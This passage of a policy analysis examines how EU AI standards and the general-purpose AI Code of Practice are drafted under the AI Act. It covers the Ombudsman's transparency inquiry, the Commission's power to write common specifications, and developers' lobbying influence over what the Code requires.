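Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and its review of their standards was meaningful and substantive. She also noted its work to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent,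 and suggested ways to do so. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The decision concerns the Commission's conduct. The Ombudsman has no authority over private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC, so her finding does not show whether large companies dominate JTC 21. Her suggestions are not binding.

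The Commission does not need a new law to seek more disclosure about who writes AI standards. Its AI standards request already makes CEN and CENELEC report every six months on how they have helped small firms and societal groups take part. The Commission could publish those parts of the reports and ask for figures on participants by type of employer in its next request. The Commission also helps fund CEN and CENELEC, and could try to make disclosure a condition of future grants. As private bodies, CEN and CENELEC can refuse such conditions, but they would have to give up the public funding or the standards request.

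### Common specifications

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications if no suitable harmonised standard is expected within a reasonable time and the standards bodies have rejected its request, missed the deadline or delivered an inadequate text. Following these specifications gives a company the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard.

Even after CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines, the European Commission said only that it would reconsider writing common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. This makes its power to write them a weak threat. A committee that expects the Commission to wait for its text, however late, has less reason to accept officials' advice on a difficult clause.

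Common specifications also have sceptics outside standards organisations and technology companies. KAN, a German body in which employers, trade unions and public authorities work together on workplace safety standards, reports in *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* that it made a critical assessment of common specifications in October 2024. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ reports the objection that common specifications could become a parallel route within the standards system. It adds that the Commission has proposed one procedure for them in the new standardisation law and a different one in a separate package of amendments. Having two procedures would give companies another matter to dispute before anyone discussed the content.

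On paper, people outside industry would have better access to the drafting of common specifications than to JTC 21's work. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires the Commission to consult an advisory forum when it drafts them, and the forum must balance commercial and non-commercial members. The Commission's managers must also publish their meetings with lobbyists, while JTC 21's experts do not have to. A consumer group could see from those records that a company had met managers several times, and ask for a meeting of its own.

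### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU has already tried taking the drafting role away from companies, in a different part of the AI Act. The Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the Code of Practice as voluntary but detailed guidance on meeting them. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics and other outside experts, led the drafting from September 2024, and the Commission published the Code in July 2025.

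Nearly 1,000 people and organisations joined the process. They could comment in writing on successive drafts and attend working group meetings. Developers could do the same, but the Commission also invited them to separate workshops with the chairs. Article 56 of the Act also gives developers a different status, since the AI Office may invite them to "participate" in drawing up codes of practice, while civil society, academics and other companies may "support the process".

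The difference in access was probably larger than the formal rules suggest. It would take almost 17 hours for 1,000 participants to speak for one minute each. In that time, 20 developers could speak for 50 minutes each. The chairs had a legitimate reason to hear more from the developers, because only they knew how they tested unreleased models. But a workshop on feasibility also gave developers a good opportunity to argue that a requirement was too expensive.

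One important change between the drafts concerned discrimination. In the first two drafts, large-scale illegal discrimination was among the risks that every developer of the most capable models had to assess. In the third, from March 2025, the chairs moved it to a list of additional risks for developers to consider. The final Code names four risks that those developers must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
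- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Developers must also follow a set process to look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A developer that never expected its model to discriminate on a large scale could therefore finish the process without testing for it.

This change reduced the testing developers had to do, but that does not prove they caused it. The chairs may have thought that discrimination depends more on how a company uses a model than on the model itself. An employer's hiring tool, for example, falls under the Act's high-risk rules whichever model it uses. Evidence of influence would have to come from developers' dated comments and workshop records.

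The Code is demanding in other areas. Gardhouse and colleagues write that the AI Act has relatively little on malicious misuse of AI agents, while the Code has extensive measures on misuse prevention and cybersecurity. Independent drafters did not simply write the least that developers would accept. But Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that the Act leaves developers a lot of discretion because it relies on codes and standards.

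Some of that discretion concerns who is responsible for risk inside a company. Commitment 8 of the Code requires developers to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. In October 2026 the European Commission published a report on how to interpret this commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which identifies the division of responsibilities as the part most in need of clarification and offers developers a detailed checklist. A public body can clarify vague wording after adoption, but in this case developers had already had more than a year to settle on their own reading.

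The Code also leaves the level of acceptable risk to developers, who define their own risk tiers and have to justify them. The European draft on risk management, written by a committee with many company experts, does much the same. The Code's independent chairs also left out a limit, so the number of company seats on a committee cannot fully explain the missing limits. Some of these risks may not be measurable yet, or developers may have been as persuasive in the workshops as they would have been on a committee.

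### Lobbying public drafters

When a public body or independent chairs draft a text, companies can no longer hold it up by refusing to join a consensus, and their employees do not write it. Companies still have the technical information, the staff to comment on every draft and the money to ask for meetings. But drafters without a product to sell can accept the useful part of a request and refuse the rest, as NIST did with Amazon's wording on developers and deployers.

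A voluntary text gives companies another kind of power, because they can refuse to sign it. Meta declined to sign the Code of Practice, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. They still have to obey the AI Act, but a code that most large developers rejected would have embarrassed the Commission and had little practical use. The chairs therefore had reason to consider what developers would accept, even though no developer had a vote. Common specifications would reduce this pressure, since they take effect without companies' signatures and a company that departs from them must justify its alternative.

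Public drafting may also be temporary. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can rely on the Code to show compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Meeting that standard then gives them a presumption of conformity, which the Code does not. If the Commission requests a standard, a developer that failed to get a requirement removed from the Code could try again in a standards committee. Companies have a similar opportunity when NIST hands one of its "zero drafts" to a private body.
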